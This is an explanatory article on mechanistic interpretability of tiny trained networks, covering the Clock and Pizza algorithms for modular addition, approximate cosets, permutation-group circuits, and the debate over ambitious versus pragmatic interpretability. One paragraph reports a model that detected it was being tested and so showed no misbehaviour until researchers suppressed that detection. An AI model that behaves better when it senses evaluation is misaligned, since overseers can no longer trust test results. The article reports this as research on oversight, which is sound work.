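# Discovering unfamiliar algorithms in small trained neural networks

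## What does it mean to find an unfamiliar algorithm in a small network?

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as examining a neural network's inner computations and turning them into algorithms that people can follow. Part of the field studies very small networks, some with only ten adjustable numbers, trained on tasks with an exact rule, such as adding two remainders, composing two permutations, or finding the second-largest number in a list. Researchers know the rule but not which procedure the trained network uses to follow it. An unfamiliar algorithm is a learned procedure that nobody had written down as a candidate before looking inside the network.

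### A network as a list of numbers

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights. A program shows the network examples, measures how wrong its answers are, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. After thousands of these steps, the network gives good answers. Nobody chose the final weights or wrote the procedure they carry out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

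Three designs turn up again and again in research on small networks. The simplest has one hidden layer of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. A second table of weights then combines the activations into one score for each possible answer. These scores are the logits, and the highest one is the network's prediction. With x for the input, W and U for the two tables of weights and b for the constants:

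h = ReLU(Wx + b), logits = Uh

ReLU looks trivial, but without it the two tables would collapse into a single one and the network could compute nothing except weighted sums.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time. Its memory is a short list of activations, the hidden state, which it updates at every step with the same weights. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of tiny networks from the Alignment Research Center, a group that does theoretical work on AI safety, contains recurrent networks of this form:

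new state = ReLU(A · old state + B · new item), and after the last item, logits = C · state

ARC also gives a version small enough to run by hand. It has two neurons and ten weights, all +1 or −1, and it finds the position of the second-largest of two numbers, that is, the smaller one. The first neuron receives each new number with weight +1, and the second neuron receives it with weight −1. Each neuron also receives its own previous activation with weight −1 and the other neuron's with weight +1. The logit for the first position is the first activation minus the second, and the logit for the second position is the second activation minus the first.

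If the network receives 3 and then 1, its neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first input. When the 1 arrives, the first neuron's sum is −3 + 0 + 1 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0, and the second neuron's sum is 3 − 0 − 1 = 2. The logits are −2 and +2, so the network correctly picks the second position.

The transformer is the design behind today's language models, and researchers also build miniature ones. An embedding table first turns each input symbol into a list of numbers. Positions in the sequence then exchange information in a step called attention. For each position, the network scores the positions it can draw on, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and mixes in information from those positions in these proportions. The weights determine both which positions score highly and what information gets copied. A feed-forward layer, much like the one-hidden-layer network above,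 then processes each position separately, and a final table of weights produces the logits. A large language model stacks many rounds of attention and feed-forward layers, while a miniature may have just one.

### Why exact tasks

An algorithmic task has an exact rule and a known right answer for every input, which makes a network trained on it easier to study. A network that adds remainders below 100 has only 10,000 possible inputs, and a laptop can run them all. When the inputs are real numbers, researchers can't try every one, but they can still use the rule to find the right answer for any input they choose. No such rule exists for the next word of a sentence. Researchers can also draw on centuries of mathematics about remainders and permutations when they interpret a network's weights. ARC also argues that large language models do these tasks easily, so anyone who hopes to understand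 a language model completely should expect to understand the tiny networks first.

Networks trained on such tasks sometimes "grok". They get every training example right early on while doing no better than chance on new ones, then much later in training their accuracy on new examples jumps to 100%. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*. *Omnigrok* (2022) describes a weaker form on images, film reviews and molecules, and *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports it in models other than neural networks.

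### Function, algorithm, implementation

"Working out what the network does" can mean learning any of three things, which people often confuse. The function is which output goes with which input. The algorithm consists of the intermediate steps that lead from input to output. The implementation is which neurons and weights carry out each step.

In ARC's hand-built network, all three are easy to see. The function is the position of the smaller number. The algorithm is to subtract one number from the other and look at the sign. In the implementation, one neuron holds the difference if it is positive, and the other holds its size if it is negative. The three can vary separately. Multiplying every weight leading into a neuron by ten and dividing every weight leading out of it by ten changes the implementation but not the algorithm or the outputs. An ordinary program that sorted the two numbers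 and read off the second would compute the same function by another algorithm.

Correct answers, even on every possible input, therefore show only which function a network computes, not how it computes it. The function is also easy to misdescribe, because a trained network rarely computes exactly what its trainers intended. One of ARC's networks, with 432 weights, finds the second-largest of ten numbers 95.3% of the time, so describing it as "finding the second-largest number" is wrong for nearly one input in twenty.

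To find the algorithm a network uses to compute a function, researchers look for circuits, which are parts of the network, with their connections, that carry out particular computations. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka divide the available methods into observation and intervention. Observation, such as reading the weights or plotting activations, suggests hypotheses. Researchers test a hypothesis through causal intervention, by changing something inside the network and checking whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. The most common intervention is ablation, which removes or blanks a part of the network, for instance by setting a neuron's activation to zero or to its average.

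For example, if the subtraction explanation is right, setting the second neuron to zero in the run with 3 and 1 should leave the network unable to decide. It does, because both logits become zero. Moving the 2 from the second neuron to the first should reverse the answer, and it does. An explanation that passes many such tests has some claim to be faithful, meaning that it describes the computation the network performs and doesn't just give the same answers.

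### Three grades of unfamiliarity

Some of the algorithms researchers find are textbook ones. In ARC's 432-weight network, two neurons together keep a running maximum, the standard way to find the largest number in a list in one pass. One neuron holds the largest number seen before the latest item, and the other holds the amount by which the latest item exceeds it (or zero). Their sum is the maximum so far. For the sequence 2, 5, 3, the pair goes from 0 and 2, to 2 and 3, to 5 and 0. The trained weights do this only approximately. Splitting the maximum between two neurons is a little odd, but any programmer would recognise the idea.

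Other findings put known mathematics to an unexpected use. The standard example is modular addition, the arithmetic of remainders, as on a clock. People might do it with simple carries, but Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that had learned a strategy based on the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves. They note that researchers understood the strategy only in retrospect. The Fourier transform was not then a familiar way to add two small numbers. This use of it is now well known, so whether an algorithm counts as unfamiliar depends on when it is judged.

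An algorithm is especially hard to recognise when no concept for it exists yet. A researcher must know what a maximum is to recognise a running maximum, and must know about waves to recognise a Fourier transform. Without the matching concept, the researcher sees only weights and activations that produce right answers, and cannot easily tell an elegant, unnamed procedure from a collection of special cases.

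Whether people can learn such ideas from machines at all is an open question, and not only for small networks. In Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), the physicist Mario Krenn expects that computers will, probably soon, produce solutions in physics that physicists cannot understand. He thinks that tools, perhaps AI tools, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. The same article describes an experiment by Been Kim of Google DeepMind, who had chess grandmasters learn concepts from the chess program AlphaZero by solving board puzzles, with no verbal explanation. Their puzzle scores improved, and their commentary suggested that they had grasped some of the ideas behind the moves. It is difficult to judge how much they had grasped, but the result is mildly encouraging because it suggests that a person can start to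 use a concept before anyone has put it into words.

Sharkey and colleagues contrast two ways of studying a network. In reverse engineering, researchers take the network apart and then ask what each part does. In the other approach, they start with a set of human concepts and search the network for parts that match. An inspector who only searches for matches can find only the concepts on the list. If the network's decisions depend on something else, the inspector will miss it and find nothing wrong.

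### Full understanding or useful parts

Researchers disagree about how much understanding to aim for. In December 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say this was partly because they were disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including their own. The podcaster Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda that year, said that in Nanda's view the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead".

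The team instead wants partial knowledge that solves a problem. Its main example is Anthropic's work on the model Sonnet 4.5, which had a misbehaviour rate of 0% on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it had become good at detecting that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a pattern linked to that detection from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. They got this result with only a very incomplete picture of the model's internals. Nanda and colleagues also list obstacles to a more complete understanding. One is self-repair, in which other parts of a network may compensate after an ablation, so that the test gives no clean result. They do not want ambitious work to stop, and call it one bet among several.

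OpenAI's Leo Gao made the opposing case the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao argues that several hypotheses often fit a model's outward behaviour, that only examining the mechanism can distinguish them, and that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to foresee when it will fail. Gao also thinks progress is measurable. A well-known circuit from 2022 needed more than two dozen attention heads (units of attention, each with 64 channels) to account for one simple behaviour. OpenAI's newer circuits explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and the behaviour persists when researchers replace everything outside the circuit with averages. Gao concedes that the comparison somewhat favours the newer work, because OpenAI trained new models to be easy to read instead of explaining existing ones. Gao also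 admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures anyone has devised.

A commenter on Gao's post argues that to answer even one question about a network with certainty, a person must rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that would invalidate the answer, but a large network contains more detail than a person can take in.

That objection and several of DeepMind's obstacles, such as long conversations and the use of outside tools, matter much less when the network has a few hundred weights. Yet ARC believes it more or less fully understands a network with 32 weights, and has failed, after substantial effort, to understand the one with 432. ARC complains that the ambitious camp has put too little work into fully understanding slightly complex networks and too much into partly understanding enormous ones. The ambition of full understanding is at least easy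 to test on tiny networks, and if it fails there, size cannot be the only problem.

Cammarata takes a more optimistic position in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), a long essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in one large language model have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, but calls this a working hypothesis. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026), and ARC's Jacob Hilton responded that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) then measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token (roughly, each word) to leave their predictions almost unchanged.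 Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grow, but the largest model still needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% are probably estimates of different quantities. One of Cammarata's neurons responds to the Titanic. A reader can learn from that label when the neuron is active, but not what the rest of the network does with the signal. Somebody could also supply the label only because they had already heard of the ship.

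## How do small networks add numbers that wrap around, as on a clock?

Modular addition starts again from zero each time it reaches a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock face the modulus is 12, so 11 + 3 gives 2. In general, (a + b) mod n is the remainder when a + b is divided by the modulus n. Small networks learn to do this perfectly, using the wave-based strategy mentioned earlier. Researchers have worked out this strategy in some detail from the networks' weights, but they still disagree about whether it is one method or two.

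### Writing a list of numbers as waves

The method uses the discrete Fourier transform, a standard way to rewrite a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency (how many times it repeats over the length of the list), a height, and a phase, which is its sideways shift. The list 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0 has eight entries but is a single wave that repeats twice. Describing a list of random numbers takes every available frequency, so the transform doesn't make it simpler. In both cases, the transform keeps all the information and changes only the basis, the set of elementary patterns that describe the list. If a few waves account for nearly all of a list, the list has a structure that was hard to see in the original numbers.

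A list with one entry for each number from 0 to 112 can be written as a constant plus waves of frequencies 1 to 56. Higher frequencies are redundant because every wave of frequency 57, for example, has the same values at whole numbers as some wave of frequency 56.

Each frequency also arranges the numbers around a circle. At frequency k, the number a sits at an angle of k × a × 360/n degrees, and its two coordinates are the cosine and sine of that angle. Frequency 1 with modulus 12 gives the ordinary clock face. At frequency 5, each step covers 150 degrees instead of 30, so neighbours such as 3 and 4 are far apart, but the twelve numbers still fill the same twelve places. Below, w stands for k × 360/n degrees, so a sits at the angle wa.

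### The network that added modulo 113

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. Its input was a, b and an equals sign. Each number was represented by a symbol with no numerical meaning, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network grokked, and its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs.

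The clue to the algorithm was that the network's internals were periodic, which co-author Tom Lieberum noticed early in the project. Plotted over all pairs of inputs, one head's attention to the input a formed a regular pattern with frequency 35, and one neuron's activations repeated with frequency 42. The researchers took the Fourier transform of the embedding table and found that only six of the 56 frequencies had any noticeable size. The later parts of the network used just five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues call these five the key frequencies.

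From there they worked out the following procedure, which runs once for each key frequency.

1. The embedding table turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb). Each number is now a point on a circle.
2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine the two points into the one at the angle w(a + b), as in the trigonometric identities

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

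   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

   The wrapping costs no extra work, because a full turn leads back to the same point.
3. The final weights compare that point with the position of every possible answer c:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This value is 1 for the right answer and less than 1 for all others. The logit for c is the sum of these values over the key frequencies.

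The last step matters because a single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. Frequency 14 gives the right answer a score of 1, but it gives 0.998 to an answer that is off by 8, because 8 × 14 is 112, one short of a full turn of 113. Frequency 35 gives that same wrong answer −0.99. The waves reinforce one another at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere, so if all five key frequencies had equal weight, the right answer would total 5 and the answer off by 8 about 1.4.

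The weights fit this account closely. The combined weights from the neurons to the logits consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, and the remainder is under 0.55% of their total size. Each pattern corresponds to a combination of neuron activations that matches cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)), with 93% to 98% of the variance explained. For 433 of the 512 individual neurons, a short formula in the waves of one frequency explains more than 85% of the variance.

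Nanda and colleagues then tested the explanation with ablations in the Fourier basis. They rewrote the logits as waves over the inputs, deleted some of the waves, and measured the loss, the error score that training reduces. The loss rose sharply when they deleted any one key frequency, but deleting any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%, so the rest of the logits had slightly hurt performance. In a separate test, they removed only the ten patterns from the neurons' activations. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

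The explanation also changed the picture of grokking by showing that the sudden improvement was the end of a gradual change inside the network. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did throughout training with only its key frequencies and without them. For the first 1,400 passes, it memorised answers. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the wave mechanism grew steadily while the loss on test pairs stayed flat. Test performance jumped afterwards, when weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, removed the memorised answers.

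The trigonometric identities are taught in school, and mathematicians have long described remainders as rotations of a circle. But the network used five circles, with the numbers scrambled on each, and added up approximate scores. A person who had thought of using rotations for this task would probably have used one circle, with the numbers in order, and measured the angle exactly.

The random starting weights seem to decide which circles a network uses. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied simpler networks with one hidden layer and found that all frequencies compete inside each neuron from the start of training. The winner is usually one that starts with a large height and with its incoming and outgoing phases nearly in line, and its lead then grows exponentially. The training method also has some influence, as *Grokking Can Be Steered*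 (2026) reports that changing the learning rule spread a network's dependence over more frequencies. The same paper tests the formula itself with modulus 31. A sum of waves in a + b − c, fitted to the logits on training pairs only, classified every unseen pair correctly in every run. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a version of the idea for modular multiplication.

### Averaging two points

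Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named the procedure above the Clock and asked whether it was the only one. The Clock has to multiply, since its identities contain products such as cos(wa) cos(wb). Attention can compute products because it multiplies information from the inputs by shares that depend on the inputs. So the researchers trained a transformer to add modulo 59 with its attention fixed so that a and b always received equal shares. This network could only add the two embeddings before they reached the neurons, but it still learned the task perfectly.

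Zhong and colleagues call its method the Pizza. It starts from the same circles but then takes the average of the two points, which lies inside the circle. For all pairs with the same answer, these midpoints lie on one line through the centre. The lines for different answers divide the disc into slices, and the network has to find out which slice the midpoint is in. In symbols, the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

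The second factor is a direction at half the angle the Clock would compute. The first sets the distance from the centre and depends only on the difference between the inputs. The network still needs to double the angle. It can do so without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every angle t, and two ReLU neurons are enough to compute an absolute value. The logits come out as

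Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The sum 11 + 3 on an ordinary clock face, with frequency 1, shows the difference. The 11 sits at 330 degrees, with coordinates (0.87, −0.50), and the 3 sits at 90 degrees, with coordinates (0, 1). (These angles run from the horizontal axis, so the picture is a clock face turned on its side.)

The Clock algorithm adds 11 and 3 by multiplying the cosines and sines of their angles. The new cosine is 0.87 × 0 − (−0.50) × 1 = 0.50, and the new sine is (−0.50) × 0 + 0.87 × 1 = 0.87. These are the coordinates of 2, at 60 degrees. The answer 2 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.87 each, and 8, on the opposite side, gets −1.

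The Pizza algorithm averages the two points. Their midpoint is (0.43, 0.25), which lies at 30 degrees, half a unit from the centre. The algorithm then uses absolute values to roughly double the angle. The first coordinate of the new point is |0.43| − |0.25|, or 0.18. The same calculation along the diagonals gives the second, (|0.43 + 0.25| − |0.43 − 0.25|) / √2, or 0.35. The point (0.18, 0.35) lies at about 63 degrees, so the nearest hour is again 2. With perfect doubling, the 2 would score 0.50 and its neighbours 0.43, half the Clock's scores and half its margin.

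The margin disappears for inputs opposite each other on the circle. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both the centre of the circle, although their sums are 8 and 10. With an odd modulus no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. Using several circles solves most of the problem, because numbers that are opposite at one frequency are usually not opposite at another. When Zhong and colleagues cut the fixed-attention network down to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. A network with ordinary attention got 100% with only three circles.

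Two measurements separate the algorithms. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. In the Pizza, the responses are the same because the logit depends only on the sum of the embeddings. In the Clock, the effect of changing one input depends on the other. Distance irrelevance measures how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its overall variation. It is low for the Pizza, whose scores depend on that difference. The fixed-attention network had a gradient symmetricity of 99.37% and a distance irrelevance of 0.17, compared with 33.36% and 0.85 for the ordinary network.

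Zhong and colleagues used these two numbers to classify many transformers they had trained, whose attention blended fixed and learned attention in varying proportions. At a constant width, networks changed fairly sharply from Pizzas to Clocks as the proportion of learned attention rose. In wider networks, this change happened at a higher proportion. The researchers' explanation is that extra width makes the ordinary layers more capable but does little for attention, whose shares remain single numbers. Some networks were near the boundary and may have used a Clock on some circles and a Pizza on others.

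These statistics cover only a minority of the networks. Zhong and colleagues filtered out every network whose embeddings did not form clean circles, which left only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. They set the others aside for later study, so they did not classify most of the networks trained in 2023 as Clock or Pizza. The embeddings of these networks formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves. Such looping curves, called Lissajous curves, appear when waves of different frequencies are plotted against one another, so these networks may still be using waves.

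### How ReLU doubles an angle

The 2023 explanations described what entered the feed-forward layer and what left it, and Zhong and colleagues ran every input and confirmed that the angle doubled. Neither team explained how hundreds of trained neurons, most of which do not behave like the absolute values in the worked example, produced that result.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found the answer in the phases. They studied fixed-attention transformers with modulus 59. Each neuron there receives a wave in a + b with some phase φ, and its outgoing weights form a wave over the possible answers with a phase of almost exactly 2φ. The neurons that share a frequency have phases spread more or less evenly around the circle. Adding up their contributions therefore amounts to estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one per neuron. The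 exact area is known:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ runs once around the circle. Half the angle goes in and the whole angle comes out. In the network they examined most closely, the sum over neurons differed from the true area by only 3% to 5%.

Yip and colleagues also tried to prove the match from the weights, without running all the inputs. They proved upper limits on the error of 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. Because these limits are below 100%, they show that the explanation captures something real about the layer, but they are far above the actual error. The researchers attribute the gap to the uneven spacing of the rectangles, whose errors partly cancel in ways they could not account for efficiently. Only 100 of 151 networks trained from different random starts had matching incoming and outgoing frequencies in every neuron.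 In those 100, the errors stayed below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

He and colleagues later tested a closely related account. ReLU is the average of x and |x|, and if the phases are evenly spread, the contributions of x cancel, leaving only |x|. The exact shape of ReLU should therefore hardly matter, as long as its replacement also has a symmetric part. They took a network trained with ReLU on modulus 23 and swapped in other functions without retraining. With |x|, x² or x⁴, the network still got every sum right. With x or x³, which have no symmetric part, accuracy fell to about 4%, roughly the same as guessing.

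He and colleagues also worked out what an idealised network of this kind computes when it has every frequency and evenly spread phases. Each neuron gives a noisy score, and they compare adding these scores to taking a majority vote, since the noise partly cancels. The logits peak at the right answer, a + b, but also have two false peaks, half as high, at 2a and 2b. The false peaks are a remnant of the Pizza's dependence on the difference between the inputs.

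A network can work by the Pizza method and still have outputs that look like the Clock's, which complicates the division between the two. Yip and colleagues studied networks with fixed attention, which should be Pizzas. Yet in the network they studied most closely, the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the logits, and the Pizza formula only 86%. For the part of the logits that comes from |x|, the figures were 85% for the Clock and 99% for the Pizza. The difference comes from a weak second wave in each neuron, usually at twice the main frequency, which corrects the output by adding to the right answer's score precisely when the two inputs are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues had noticed extra circles with the same effect, but thought that they contributed little to the finished network.

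### A remainder theorem with approximate remainders

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of a single algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows that several calculations with smaller moduli can replace one with a large modulus. Since 12 = 3 × 4 and 3 and 4 share no factor, a number from 0 to 11 can be identified from its remainders when divided by 3 and by 4. Dividing 11 + 3 by 3 leaves 2, so the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. Dividing it by 4 also leaves 2, so the answer must also be 2, 6 or 10, and the only number on both lists is 2.

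Each of these lists is a coset, a set of numbers that all leave the same remainder when divided by a factor of the modulus. A neuron can represent cosets exactly if its frequency shares a factor with the modulus. With modulus 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it has the same height at 1, 7, 13 and so on. But 113 and 59 are prime, so they have no useful factors, and a network trained with either modulus has no exact cosets to represent.

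McCracken and colleagues therefore loosen the definition. For a frequency f that shares no factor with n, let d be the step that moves the wave forward by the smallest possible amount, one nth of a full turn. An approximate coset around a number c is then a run of such steps in both directions:

{c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d}

Neighbouring members of an approximate coset may be far apart in ordinary order, but the wave has nearly the same height at each. With modulus 113 and frequency 14, the step has size 8, and an approximate coset around 50 might be 34, 42, 50, 58 and 66. Frequency 14 alone could therefore hardly separate the right answer from one that was off by 8. The researchers prove that if the neurons in the first layer follow simple waves, each is active only on an approximate coset that contains the right answer. Several frequencies give several approximate cosets, and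 the right answer stands out because it is in all of them. The classical theorem intersects lists, but networks add up scores, so a near miss gets a lower score instead of being ruled out.

How many frequencies does that take? McCracken and colleagues consider an idealised network that picks m frequencies at random and gives each answer the sum of its m cosine scores. With probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δ × m, provided that

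m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, ρ = 1/2 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 3.86, so four frequencies suffice. With four frequencies chosen at random, there is at least a 50% chance that the right answer, with a score of 4, leads all 112 others by more than 0.4. Raising the probability to 99% takes eight frequencies. A modulus ten times as large adds only about two, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of n. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied had five frequencies. The theorem gives only a sufficient number of frequencies and does not explain why training should stop near that number.

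The experiments covered networks with one to four layers, both with and without attention. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, whether the modulus was a prime, a power of two or another number. In a large share of the training settings, the researchers could replace the neurons with fitted waves without losing accuracy. In the deeper layers of transformers, they had to add terms in a + b to the fitted waves, like those in the Clock's identities. With modulus 66, where exact cosets exist, networks of every design learned the frequencies that produce them more often than other frequencies.

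Networks with a single hidden layer and no trained embedding table were a clear exception to the logarithmic rule. They learned every available frequency, about n/2 of them, as the network of He and colleagues did with modulus 23. Adding a layer or an embedding table reduced the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why.

The researchers say they had expected composite moduli to produce the Chinese Remainder Theorem itself, and early results looked promising. Then they noticed that networks often learned just one frequency that fitted the theorem, alongside others that did not, and that the two kinds of neuron behaved alike. So they kept the theorem and relaxed its central concept. The relaxed version predicts how many frequencies a network will learn. But it says little about the mechanism, since almost any network that adds up waves with a few different frequencies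 will satisfy it, which makes it less surprising that Clocks and Pizzas both do. The researchers suggest that it may extend to networks trained on permutations, where others have reported circuits built on cosets.

### One algorithm or two

In a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, largely the same group (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that Clock and Pizza networks barely differ in practice. They downloaded the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped the neurons by frequency, and looked at the sums that reach each group before ReLU. In both networks, these sums filled a disc, the shape produced by averaging pairs of points on a circle, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. If the network with learned attention were a pure Clock, its sums would trace a circle instead,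 because the angles would already have been added.

The researchers then trained 703 networks of each of four designs. On their own measure, which records the pair of inputs that activates each neuron most, fixed and learned attention were almost the same. They were 0.02 to 0.03 apart, while the most different designs were 0.26 to 0.29 apart. The design that stood out gives networks the two embeddings side by side, without adding them. These networks keep the positions of a and b separate, and their sums form a torus, the surface of a ring. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this design in the same family, since the disc is a flattened projection of that torus. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

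Their own data give the opposing view some support. When they recomputed the two measurements of Zhong and colleagues, neither could classify every individual network correctly, but on gradient symmetricity the two attention designs were still far apart as groups, at 0.78. They also report that a few neurons in the networks with learned attention receive a term in a + b before ReLU, which only multiplication could put there. So learned attention does some of the multiplication that the Clock requires, though apparently not much. The original evidence for the Clock does not settle the matter either, because Nanda and colleagues fitted their formulas to neurons after ReLU, where products can appear even if they were absent from the input that the later team examined.

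Part of the dispute is factual, and the evidence now favours the view that most of the multiplication happens at the ReLU, regardless of what the attention does. The rest is about how much detail the description of an algorithm should include. Adding two angles and averaging two points involve different steps, and only averaging fails when the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle. But both can be described more broadly as placing numbers on several circles and adding up the scores. Under that description they are the same procedure, and the failure is a detail that circles with other frequencies correct.

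Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, argue that this is unavoidable, because a definition of "the same algorithm" that fixes no level of detail leads to absurd results. They also show that sameness can come in degrees. They hand-built transformers that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, using four methods based on sorting and two based on counting, and made 100 variants of each. They then used the activations alone to compute a similarity score, where 1 means indistinguishable. The score averaged 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Clock and Pizza may be related like two of the sorting methods, which differ in their steps but are far more similar to each other than to counting.

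## Why did researchers read different algorithms from the same permutation networks?

The disagreement over Clock and Pizza is partly about networks with different attention. For permutations, two teams trained the same design of network, with a single hidden layer, on the same task of combining two reorderings of five objects, but they reported different algorithms. A third team then found structure that both had missed.

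### Permutations, cosets and matrices

A permutation is a rule for reordering things, such as a row of cards. Three cards, A, B and C, have six permutations. Swapping the first two places and then the last two turns ABC into BAC and then BCA. Doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives ACB and then CAB, so the order matters, unlike in addition. Five cards have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 ordered pairs of permutations. Below, the inputs are two permutations, a and b, and the correct answer, ab, is the result of doing b first and then a.

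The permutations of a row of cards form a group, which is a set of operations that can be combined and undone without leaving the set. The remainders from the last section also form a group under addition. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. With three cards, doing nothing and swapping the cards in the first two places form a subgroup, because combining them always gives one of the two. They are the only permutations that leave the third card where it is.

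A coset is the set of permutations produced by carrying out each member of a subgroup and then the same fixed permutation. Here the six permutations fall into three cosets of two, according to where the third card, C, goes. It ends up third in ABC and BAC, second in ACB and BCA, and first in CAB and CBA. If the fixed permutation comes first instead, the cosets group the permutations by which card ends up third. The even permutations, those that take an even number of swaps, form another subgroup. It has only two cosets, the even permutations and the odd ones.

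Permutations also have a description in terms of matrices, which are tables of numbers. Swapping the first two of three places becomes

0 1 0
1 0 0
0 0 1

with a 1 in row i and column j if the card in place j moves to place i. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. Any way of assigning matrices to the members of a group that has this property is a representation, and it is irreducible if it does not split into smaller ones. The 3 × 3 matrices do split. They never change the sum of the three numbers they act on, and setting that sum aside leaves 2 × 2 matrices that split no further. If the cards sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, these smaller matrices are the six rotations and reflections that fit the triangle back onto itself.

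In the same way, each permutation of five cards corresponds to a 4 × 4 matrix, which moves the five corners of a four-dimensional relative of the triangle. Mathematicians call this the standard representation. The sign representation assigns +1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones. The permutations of five cards have seven irreducible representations in all, with matrices of sizes 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. In modular addition, each frequency corresponds to an irreducible representation that turns numbers into rotations of a circle.

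### Multiplying matrices

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) used this correspondence to extend the explanation of modular addition to every finite group. Their algorithm has three steps, where ρ(a) is the matrix that represents the group element a.

1. The input weights turn a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The hidden layer multiplies them, which gives ρ(ab).
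3. For each possible answer c, the output weights multiply ρ(ab) by the matrix of c⁻¹, the permutation that undoes c, and add up the numbers on the diagonal:

   logit for c = tr(ρ(ab) ρ(c⁻¹))

The sum of the diagonal, or trace, is largest when c is the right answer, because c⁻¹ then undoes ab and the product is the matrix that changes nothing. With the rotation matrices of modular addition, the formula becomes 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the Clock. In the standard representation, the trace is the number of cards that ab and c send to the same place, minus one. It is 4 for the right answer and 2 for an answer with two cards swapped.

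The project began with a conversation at a party, where Joe Benton and Sam Marks noticed the link between representation theory and permutations of five elements. Marks also contributed the core idea of the algorithm. Chughtai and colleagues knew of no earlier description of it. They trained a network with 128 hidden neurons on 40% of the pairs until it grokked, then looked for the algorithm in it and presented four kinds of evidence that the network used it.

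The researchers began with the logits, which can be checked without examining the network's internals. The logits correlated with the traces of just two representations, the standard one (0.767) and the sign (0.509). Together, these traces accounted for 84.8% of their variance. When the researchers kept only this part of the logits, the loss on unseen pairs fell by 70%.

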